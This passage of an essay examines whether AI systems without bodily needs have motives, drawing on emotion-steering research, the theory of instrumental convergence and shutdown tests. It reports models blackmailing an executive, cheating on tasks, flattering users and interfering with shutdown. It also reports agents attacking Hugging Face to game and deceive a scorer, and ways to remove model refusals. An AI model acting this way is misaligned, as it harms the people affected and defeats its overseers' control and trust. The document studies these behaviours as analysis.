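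These experiments count against Damasio's mechanism, but healthy players' skin responses cannot show why the patients decide badly. In *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol take the research on patients to suggest that emotion has a key role in practical decisions, and treat bodily markers as one proposed account of how it works. The card game is still used despite the dispute. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, note that it has been a standard clinical test since 2007, for 13 psychiatric and neurological conditions.

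If Simon and Damasio are even partly right, a designer can leave emotions such as fear and sadness out of a machine but must give it another way to redirect its attention and rank its options quickly. The substitute need not involve a body. Damasio himself thought that the brain often skips the bodily change and uses only its own representation of one. Chess programs have long scored positions numerically so that they don't have to follow every line of play to the end of the game, and reinforcement learning often trains similar estimates. The patients also give us reason not to infer good judgement from high test scores, in machines as well as in people.

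### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Language models have no bodies, but they learn from text that people wrote. Representing anger helps a model predict what an angry customer will write next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity while it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also occurred in emotionally neutral text. This gave one vector (a long list of numbers) per emotion, which describes how the model's activity shifts when, say, desperation is relevant. The vectors'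 activation depended on meaning as well as wording. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, raising only the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed the activation.

A vector might merely accompany a behaviour without affecting it. To find out, the researchers used steering, in which they add a multiple of the vector to the model's activity as it runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

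Here *h* is the activity, *v* is the emotion vector and *α* sets the strength. At a strength of 0.05, the addition is 5% as large as the typical activity at that point in the network.

In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers used its choices to rate each activity with the chess Elo system. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the standard Elo formula, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would now win about 77% of comparisons with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

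Steering also affected more serious choices. In one scenario, the model played a fictional company's AI assistant, which learned from emails that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards desperation at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and steering away from calm raised it to 66%. Steering towards calm, or away from desperation, reduced it to zero. In programming tasks with no honest solution, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with desperation strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly amplified. A model steered towards desperation sometimes cheated while writing in an even tone, with no sign of desperation in the text.

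Some of the results fit Simon's theory well. Strong anger made the model worse at blackmail, because it told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Suppressing nervousness made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral doubts. An emotion-like state can therefore usefully restrain the model, so removing it isn't simply an improvement. In a long programming session without steering, the desperation vector became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget and still had work to do. Running short of a resource had an effect somewhat like pressure, even though the model could not be hungry.

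The steering experiments are good evidence that these representations can cause behaviour. The evidence about ordinary use is weaker because it rests on correlations and selected examples. The blackmail test also had to use an early version of the model because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test.

None of this shows that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues stress that they do not claim it does. They describe "functional emotions", patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on internal representations of emotion. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user and of fictional characters. The vectors also mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. But a motive, as defined here, need not be felt. If a model makes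 worse decisions under pressure, it has not escaped the constraint, even if it feels nothing.

### Anxiety scores and outbursts

Psychologists have also given language models questionnaires designed for people. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate 20 statements about a person's current state, such as "I am tense", from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which counts as little or no anxiety in a person. When a traumatic story of about 300 words preceded each statement, the average rose to 67.8, well inside the range for high anxiety. The score was 61.6 after a story about a road accident and 77.2 after one about military combat. Adding a relaxation exercise after the story brought the average down to 44.4. Neutral texts raised the score less than the stories and lowered it less than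 the exercises.

Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor and say that language models do not experience emotions as people do. They based the stories on a first-person account, so GPT-4 may have answered as the narrator would, as expected of a system trained to continue text. The scores may therefore not describe a state of the model.

The results also depend on how researchers present the questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study of other questionnaires in which ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a test when they received it whole, and gave answers that made them look healthy. Their symptom scores rose considerably when the questions came one at a time. A person's answers can vary with the setting too, but a score that changes this much is poor evidence of any lasting condition.

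*Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making* gave three models, including ChatGPT-5, a grocery budget of $27, $54 or $108 and had them shop before and after reading traumatic stories. Across 2,250 runs, the stories consistently made the baskets less nutritious. The health score fell by 0.081 to 0.126, which was large compared with the usual variation between runs (1.07 to 2.05 standard deviations). A purely rational shopper would have ignored the stories, which had nothing to do with groceries. TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) reports that six models tended to complete sentences more negatively after researchers induced sadness in them. The researchers attribute such responses to patterns in the training data and do not think the models have real emotions.

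Language models show these tendencies to very different degrees, which suggests that learning from human writing does not make them inevitable. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks, many of them impossible, and repeatedly rejected their answers. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In conversations with eight replies, more than 70% of the replies from Google's Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5, and the model wrote statements such as "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Google's Gemini models also showed elevated distress. For every model from other developers, the share was below 1%.

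The difference seems to come from the later stages of training. Soligo and colleagues compared three model families before and after those stages. The early versions were about equally prone to expressing distress. Later training made Gemma more prone to it and Qwen and OLMo less so. Reassuring Gemma helped only partly, since 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or more in shorter conversations. But training it to prefer the calm reply in each of 280 pairs cut the share of highly frustrated replies across all the tests from 35% to 0.3%, without measurable harm to its abilities. A post on the forum LessWrong, *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, finds that the next version, Gemma 4, does not seem to get as frustrated.

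Brief training can greatly reduce a model's emotional behaviour, which it can't do in people. However, developers may not always know whether they have reduced the emotion inside the model or only its expression. Soligo and colleagues found signs that their training suppressed negative emotion inside Gemma as well as in its words, but they warn that removing only the expression might be dangerous in more capable models. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalising emotional language could teach a model to conceal its internal processes.

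### Company and approval

Social life constrains people in at least three ways. They want company and approval, a group can sway their judgement, and they need the cooperation of others who may refuse.

A model does not need company. If nobody writes to it for a month, it does no calculation in that time and works just as well afterwards. But people's approval affects how developers train it. In one common method, people compare possible answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. People often like to hear that they are right, which may be one reason why models flatter users and agree with false claims, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Such a model is disposed to please people even though it has no need to. Too much flattery can also displease users. Sofroniew and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after widespread complaints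 about flattery.

Their own experiments tested the link between warmth and flattery. In one example, a user says their paintings predict the future. Unsteered, Claude politely explains that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggests sealing a dated painting with a witness. Steered towards "loving", it tells the user not to fear their gift. Steered away from "loving", it rejects the idea more bluntly. Across all the tests, steering towards happy, loving or calm made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

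People face this trade-off when, for example, they criticise a friend's novel and risk the friendship. A machine has no friendship to lose, but it faces the trade-off because the two tendencies seem to share some of the same internal mechanisms. Sofroniew and colleagues hope that training can separate them, so that a model could disagree firmly and still be kind.

### Pressure from a group

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Alone, they almost never made a mistake. When everyone else in the room (all of them working for Asch) gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it about a third of the time, partly because they did not want to stand out.

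A model has no reason to fear standing out, but what others say can still change its answer. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude with emotion vectors affected whether it held its position or gave in when a user criticised its earlier answers. In a simpler analogy, Liu found that contradictory statements can crowd out a fact even without social pressure. Other people's opinions reach a model as text, and a large amount of text contradicting a correct statement can outweigh it.

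Conformity matters most when the members of a group are supposed to check one another. Suppose eleven agents each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If ten of them repeat what the first one says, the group is right only 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone. Copies of one model share mistakes, so they lose some of the benefit of voting even before any of them conforms.

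### Teams in which nobody checks

Groups can also fail because each member leaves a problem to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what seemed to be a person having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed that only they could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could hear it too.

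Srinivasan and colleagues tested for it by having either one AI agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with perfect choices, that costs (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to miss the safety target or exceed the budget.

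The teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did, and greater capability did not reliably reduce the problem. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting readers, who mostly preferred the misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

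To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Team members did each of these less often. Many saw a problem outside their own part of the job but ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases on average. Once the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the difference fell to 3.9 points.

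This calculation can't prove that the lack of checking caused the harm, since a generally more careful run might have had both more tests and a better program. The experiments with remedies are more convincing. When the manager put one programmer in charge of safety for the whole system, with permission to change anyone's files, teams caught 26.4 points more cases than ordinary teams did. A written statement of the safety requirements added 15.2 points by itself, apparently by making the agents more cautious rather than more responsible. Both measures together added 31.8 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only some models. The result may not hold everywhere, because the link between responsibility and the gap was weaker in the recommender task and all five models came from one company.

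Unlike Darley and Latané's students, the agents probably didn't hold back from fear of embarrassment. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, so an agent told to write one module has some reason to leave the others alone. An agent that rewrote everything it disliked would cause other problems. The difficulty comes from dividing up work, so it remains even when the workers have no feelings. It also qualifies the case for copying, since somebody has to organise the copies, and a group of them may behave worse than one would alone.

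### Rulers and their helpers

Anyone who wants power faces another kind of social constraint. A ruler needs other people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fight wars, and those people can refuse, leak plans, work slowly or change sides. David Hume observed in 1741 that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards by their opinion. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, but the forces refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

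AI could remove this check. If machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would need far fewer willing people, perhaps almost none. If a plan needs 100 people, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing, and a single refusal ruins it, the chance that all of them comply is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If 100 copies of one model do the work instead and all make the same choice, with the same 2% chance of refusing, the chance is 98%. Real plans can usually survive a few refusals, but people who decide independently still provide protection that identical copies do not. In this argument the ruler escapes the constraint, but an AI that sought power for itself would gain the same advantage if its copies cooperated with it.

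The usual reply is that AI runs on hardware that other people own. A would-be dictator who rents computers depends on a company that can cancel the contract, on staff who can switch off the machines, and on the people who supply power and spare parts. This dependence is a real check today, and it applies equally to an AI acting on its own. But its strength depends on how independent the owners are. A government may own the data centres or be able to seize them, and the head of an AI company already controls many of them. Even where the check holds, the power to refuse may rest with a few thousand technicians instead of a whole army, and the technicians may not know what the machines are doing.

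Models can refuse too, because developers train them to reject harmful requests. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude for ways to keep young, low-income players spending money on a game of chance. Claude refused, and the anger vector was active while it reasoned about the request. If every copy of a model refused an order, a ruler who relied on it would lose the entire workforce at once.

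Whoever holds a model's weights can remove this check. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others, who switched off refusal completely by deleting a single direction in a model's internal activity. A ruler can bribe or threaten soldiers but cannot directly remove their ability to refuse. Splitting the work among agents may be enough to get around the check without editing any model. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters, and teams using Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did. They cite earlier research by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who showed that people can combine individually safe models to do harmful work that none could reliably do alone.

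## Whether a being without biological needs would want anything

A model that flatters its user or refuses an order has a motive of some kind, although it has no hunger and no body to protect. People disagree about what a far more capable machine would want. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun expect it to have no wish to survive or to rule, because such wishes came from evolution. Philosophers who follow Hans Jonas doubt that anything could matter to it. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom think almost any lasting goal would give it reasons to keep running and gather resources. Language models may also pick up human motives without the needs behind them, because they learn from people's writing.

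### Intelligence without a will to power

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador defended the most reassuring view in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals have a drive to survive, and some have a drive to dominate, because natural selection favoured those drives.
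3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So they have no such drives, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

Zador and LeCun take their evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. In both species the males sometimes fight over females, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun has made the same point about people. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* quotes him as saying that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. He expects AI to surpass people in every domain, but he thinks people will keep setting the agenda because only people want to.

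The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He found it telling that forecasters rarely imagine AI developing along female lines, fully able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

The elephants and orangutans show that a clever animal need not be domineering. It is less clear that AI systems have escaped selection. Developers keep the models that do well and drop the others, and customers do much the same. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that this competition would favour selfish systems. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, compares the process to domestication instead. Most dogs are docile because breeders selected for docility. The comparison is fair as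 long as people do the selecting, but it would fail for AIs that copied themselves without supervision, since the copies that spread best would become the most common, whatever people wanted.

The larger weakness is in the final step, because evolution may not be the only source of a wish to survive. A machine might avoid being switched off because it has a job to finish. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had debated the subject for years without addressing this possibility. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his partial answer, which is that a system that made paperclips, oblivious to every other goal, would be "artificially stupid", and no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and give it power. This is mainly a prediction about engineers, and it overlooks a machine that knows exactly what people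 want but pursues something else.

LeCun has not changed his mind, but he now gives other reasons. In an interview described by Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed recent incidents with AI agents on poor oversight and badly designed test environments. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), in a Korean news report headlined *AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction*. He said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity, that outside mathematics and software it only reproduced what people already knew, and that progress would be too gradual for a superhuman ruler to appear suddenly. His claims about the limits of current AI are reassuring only as long as those limits remain. The 2019 argument was broader because it covered machines of any intelligence.

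### Whether anything can matter to a machine

Jonas, who wrote on the subject in the 1950s and 1960s, argued that things can be good or bad for a creature because it has a metabolism. A stone remains a stone without doing anything, but an animal exists only as long as it keeps taking in matter and energy and rebuilding itself. Because its existence is always at risk, food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anybody thinks. A machine, Jonas observed, exists whether or not it is running, so it has nothing to lose by stopping. Di Paolo's view that language models have no stake in what happens belongs to the same tradition.

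In a 1979 paper on understanding language, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that "computers don't give a damn". He argued that a story about shame or betrayal is easier to follow for someone whose own life can go badly.

In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Bruiger (2018) uses pain to explain how values could arise from having a body. A reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface, but if the skin is already damaged, the pain continues and makes the person protect the hand while it heals. Bruiger regards this pain as a valuation that the organism makes for its own sake. Machines produce something other than themselves, and he thinks they have only their programmers' priorities. He allows that a future machine might maintain itself and have its own values. But its makers could influence those values only in the limited way that adults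 influence children, so they would have to give up control of the machine to make it autonomous.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio accepted much of this reasoning in 2019 and suggested building robots that could come to harm. The robots would be made from soft materials, with sensors throughout, and would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits, as the human body does with its temperature. This kind of regulation is called homeostasis. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, which Man and Damasio hoped would make it more flexible and perhaps give it something like feelings. They also saw a role for empathy, so that the robot would respond to harm done to others. The obvious risk of such a design is that a robot that has to protect itself has a motive to stop people from switching it off, the same motive whose absence Zador and LeCun welcomed.

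It is hard to say which physical processes are enough for something to matter to a system. A candle flame also has to keep taking in fuel and oxygen to exist, but nobody thinks it cares whether it goes out. Jonas's followers can answer that a flame, unlike an organism, doesn't regulate itself. But many computer chips regulate themselves in a simple way, by slowing down when they overheat. Jonas's followers can still exclude chips because they don't repair or rebuild themselves, though each exclusion makes the theory depend on more than need.

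A more serious objection is that Jonas and his followers may be right about caring and still tell us little about behaviour. A heat-seeking missile has no stake in reaching an aircraft, but it turns when the aircraft turns. It has a motive in the sense used here, a state that steers it towards an outcome, and its lack of a stake makes the pilot no safer. A defender might reply that a system without stakes will give up or go astray as soon as it meets something its makers did not foresee. That described most software in 1979 well, but the evidence from 2026 shows that it no longer fits AI agents well.

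People care about many things that do nothing for their bodies, such as prime numbers and football clubs. Biological needs may explain how animals came to care about anything without limiting what a mind can pursue.

### A machine that fetches coffee

Bostrom partly agrees with Pinker and LeCun. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he writes that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury, reproduction or reputation. He defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, such as that a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals,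 and that a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis concerns what is possible and gives no probabilities. It also doesn't imply that a superintelligence would have a strange goal or that engineers could easily give it a good one.

Bostrom departs from Pinker and LeCun with his next thesis, instrumental convergence. He argues that some things are useful for almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is one example. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can, in many situations, do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. It therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own existence.

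Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008, calling such tendencies "basic drives" that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Besides self-protection, his list included acquiring resources and becoming better at reaching one's goals. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. He points out that most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

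The computer scientist Stuart Russell used an example to argue this point against LeCun in a 2019 online debate. He imagined a machine whose only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee. It does not fear death or enjoy power. It succeeds 99% of the time if nothing interferes, but there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The machine can leave the switch alone or disable it first.

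Suppose a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a 99% chance of succeeding if it stays on, but a 5% chance of being switched off first. If it leaves its off switch alone, the chance of coffee is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. If it disables the switch, the chance is 99%. A machine that compares its options only by the chance of coffee will disable the switch. By the same reasoning, it should prevent anyone from giving it a new goal, since a machine with the goal of fetching tea will not bring coffee. If the café charges for coffee, the machine also has a reason to get money. None of these motives depends on a need for food or company.

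The argument depends heavily on coffee being the machine's only objective. LeCun replied that a designer would have to be quite incompetent not to add safeguards to that objective. In this example, a very small penalty is enough. Disabling the switch raises the chance of coffee by 0.0495, so a penalty equivalent to a tenth of a cup would make the machine leave the switch alone. But the designer has to specify what counts as disabling the switch, because the machine might instead lock the kitchen door or wait until its owner has gone out. Penalising these tricks one at a time works only if the designer anticipates each of them.

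Another approach is to make the machine unsure about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this case in 2017. Suppose the machine estimates a 90% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 10% chance that it does 50 points of harm, perhaps because the owner is allergic to the milk. Disabling the switch and going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. If the owner knows about the allergy and would stop the bad plan, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. This gives the machine a reason to let itself be switched off. The reason disappears if the machine becomes certain of what the owner wants, and it weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

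Bostrom notes that an agent that can copy itself may not care much whether one particular copy survives, as long as something with the same goal does. In that sense, he considers preserving goals more fundamental than self-preservation, though he lists exceptions here too. If others could inspect an agent's goals, for example, it might change them to make its promises believable.

### Agents that do not maximise anything

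Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful AI systems have to work like the coffee machine, which considers every option and always takes the best one. No physical system can do all the calculation that perfect maximising requires, so real systems can only approximate it, some very loosely. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20 degrees, while a very sophisticated one might open windows, upgrade the house or build a mining empire to pay for heating. Between these extremes, Grace imagines a robot made up of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to do it, and it would have no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

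Grace also thinks customers may prefer AI systems that are not strong maximisers. Employers often favour staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways, and if strong maximisers tend to cause damage, buyers have a reason to avoid them. She concedes that there is also an incentive to build systems that work out their own strategy, because they save people the work, and she does not claim to know which incentive is stronger.

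A goal can also be too short-lived to give a system much reason to gather resources or protect itself. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time raising money for chess research. Once the coffee is on the table, the coffee machine's goal gives it nothing more to do. If its goal is to keep its owner supplied with coffee for the next fifty years, it has much more reason to guard against power cuts and being switched off. The argument from instrumental goals is therefore much stronger for systems with long-term goals. Whether anyone will build such systems is a separate question, but companies have good commercial reasons to do so, since running a business or a research programme takes years.

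In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that the thesis relies too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms. He argues that properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside, so they need not develop ambitions of their own. The coffee example seems to answer the first objection, since it doesn't depend on biology. His point about conditional goals is stronger. A machine whose goal is "fetch coffee unless someone tells you to stop" gains nothing by ignoring the order, though it might still gain by preventing anyone from giving one.

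### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to define instrumental convergence mathematically. They considered an agent that moves through a set of possible situations, or states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. They defined the agent's power in a state as, roughly, how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged across many reward functions. Having money gives an agent more power under this definition because money helps with many goals.

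Turner and colleagues compared two actions, where the futures that remain possible after the first include a structural copy of all the futures that remain possible after the second. They proved that if the numbers in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the resulting reward functions as the second. When the first action leaves many more options open, it can be optimal for far more than half of them.

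Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and choose among three other permanent states. Only the final state matters, and each of the four states has a different reward. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 6 give the highest reward to shutdown and 18 give it to one of the other states, so staying on is optimal in three quarters of the cases, although nothing in the set-up favours survival. If staying on gave the agent a choice of 999 states, the proportion would be 99.9%.

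The mathematics is sound, but it applies to optimal agents, which training doesn't produce. It also counts all the shuffled rewards equally, although developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner himself has since warned against treating the result as evidence about trained systems.

The proportion also depends on how we count outcomes. In the example, shutdown is a single state. But the world continues after a machine is switched off, and a machine with a goal about the world could care what happens afterwards. If we divide "off" into three states according to what happens next, a random assignment of rewards no longer favours the "on" states by three to one. The machine would still benefit from being able to choose among the states that remain open to it, but that is a narrower point about control.

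The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similarly limited conclusion in 2024. He used decision theory to ask what an agent would do if its basic desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more options later. He did not find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, the other items on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

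The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether power in the theorem's sense is the kind that people worry about. An agent can keep a few options open without disempowering humanity, and it can want some resources without pursuing them to the point of catastrophe. He also objects that a count of reward functions is not a probability. Nearly all possible arrangements of ink on a page are nonsense, but we can infer little from that about what a printer will produce, because someone has chosen the text.

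These criticisms considerably weaken the theorem as a forecast, but they weaken the coffee machine example less because it doesn't depend on a claim about most goals. The example requires only that a particular machine has a goal it can serve better by staying on, that it notices this, and that none of its other goals outweighs the gain. Researchers can test whether a trained system meets those conditions.

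### Motives without the needs behind them

Today's language models got most of their tendencies from learning to predict text, rather than from evolution or careful design. People with bodies wrote nearly all of that text, and their novels, diaries and arguments are full of characters who fear death, want credit and stand by their friends. To predict such characters well, a model has to represent their motives and emotions. Developers then train it to answer as an assistant, another character built from what the model has already learned. A model could therefore act on a fear of death without being able to die, much as Claude's internal representations of desperation can influence its choices without any hunger or danger causing them.

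Bostrom suggested in 2012 that a machine copied in detail from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, but he warned that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Language models inherit less directly, through the writing of millions of people, and such corruption seems more likely in their case. Their training text also includes plenty of science fiction, so a model asked to play a computer about to be switched off has many examples of how such scenes usually go.

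The best objection to taking a model's apparent wish to survive at face value is the 2023 proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that we understand a language model's talk of itself as role play. An actor can beg for mercy on stage without wanting it. Quanta Magazine describes a test that Hinton had cited as evidence that chatbots "want to survive like we do". The researchers told the model to promote renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that the company no longer shared this goal and was therefore shutting the model down. The material also described how the model might copy itself to a new server. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the threat to it and the way out, the test is good evidence that a model can follow a plot but weak evidence that it would develop a wish to survive by itself.

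However, role play can do real damage when the character has access to real tools, such as the ability to run commands on a computer. To predict what a system will do, it is more useful to know which roles it adopts, and how easily, than whether it is sincere. Developers can also change the roles. The work on Gemma's outbursts showed that further training can nearly remove a tendency the model picked up earlier, so a model need not keep the motives it first gets from human writing.

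### What agents have pursued in practice

Tests of whether models resist shutdown became common in 2025. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple problems and told them they would be shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then examined the set-up and suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the models they tested complied. Palisade later reported that clearer instructions reduced the resistance in other models but did not always end it. A strong tendency to finish the task, with shutdown as an obstacle, explains most of the results, since a strong wish to live would probably not disappear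 after one extra sentence.

The most detailed evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on around 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged.

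The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test would score them. An unintended flaw in the test had given many of them an impossible task, and they wanted a passing score anyway. They already had a way to work out the answers, although Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find agents stealing them. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly for clues about the scorer. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their own records always wanted to deceive this scorer, not a human.

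Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, although LeCun commented that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He is right that they did not rebel against their task and that better isolation would have prevented the attack. But METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been active on their shared message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part.

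This is roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom would expect of agents that care a great deal about a score. The agents sought access and information because these were useful, and showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake. This behavior also counts against the hope that useful agents will be like Grace's tidying robot, since these agents spent days looking for strange new routes to their goal. It also rebuts the suggestion that a system without a body will give up when it meets something unforeseen.

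Research into the scorer often required an agent to risk its own task, and some agents volunteered. Cotra reports that several ended their own runs early as a result. An animal with a strong survival instinct would be unlikely to do this for strangers. Bostrom's remark that software may care little about any one copy partly explains this, but only if the agents shared a goal. Each had its own task, and Cotra writes that they often helped their "peers" or tried to make the whole group more capable even when this didn't help with that task. Some pressed others to make sacrifices, in what she calls "a very human way". Agents often wrote with great excitement when they came across the others.

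This behaviour could plausibly come from human writing, which contains a great deal about loyalty to a group. It could also come from training that rewards helpfulness, or from practice at working alongside other agents. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings don't show which of these explanations is right.

The 1,200 agents that METR studied may also not be typical, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in these experiments and these were the ones that had found the message board. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour. Still, the records cover several days of unscripted behaviour, which makes them better evidence about motives than a scenario in which researchers supply the threat and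 the escape. In them, agents with no biological needs pursued a score very persistently, and sometimes gave up their own chance of getting it to help one another.

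## Whether an AI would ever have enough

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days towards a passing score, but that is a goal an agent can reach. A superintelligence might be just as persistent and still stop once it had what it wanted. That depends on whether it would reach satiation, the point at which more of something no longer adds value for whoever has it.

### Wants that end and wants that don't

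In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that "the narrow capacity of the human stomach" limits everyone's desire for food, but that the desire for fine houses, clothes and furniture seems to have no limit. The popular claim that a mind without a body would always want more depends on treating this contrast as a rule.

The rule that bodily wants can be satisfied and other wants can't has plenty of exceptions. Wanting to visit every station on the London Underground doesn't come from a bodily need, but the want is satisfied once the person has visited them all. The wish to stay alive and healthy is bodily, yet many people never feel they have had enough life.

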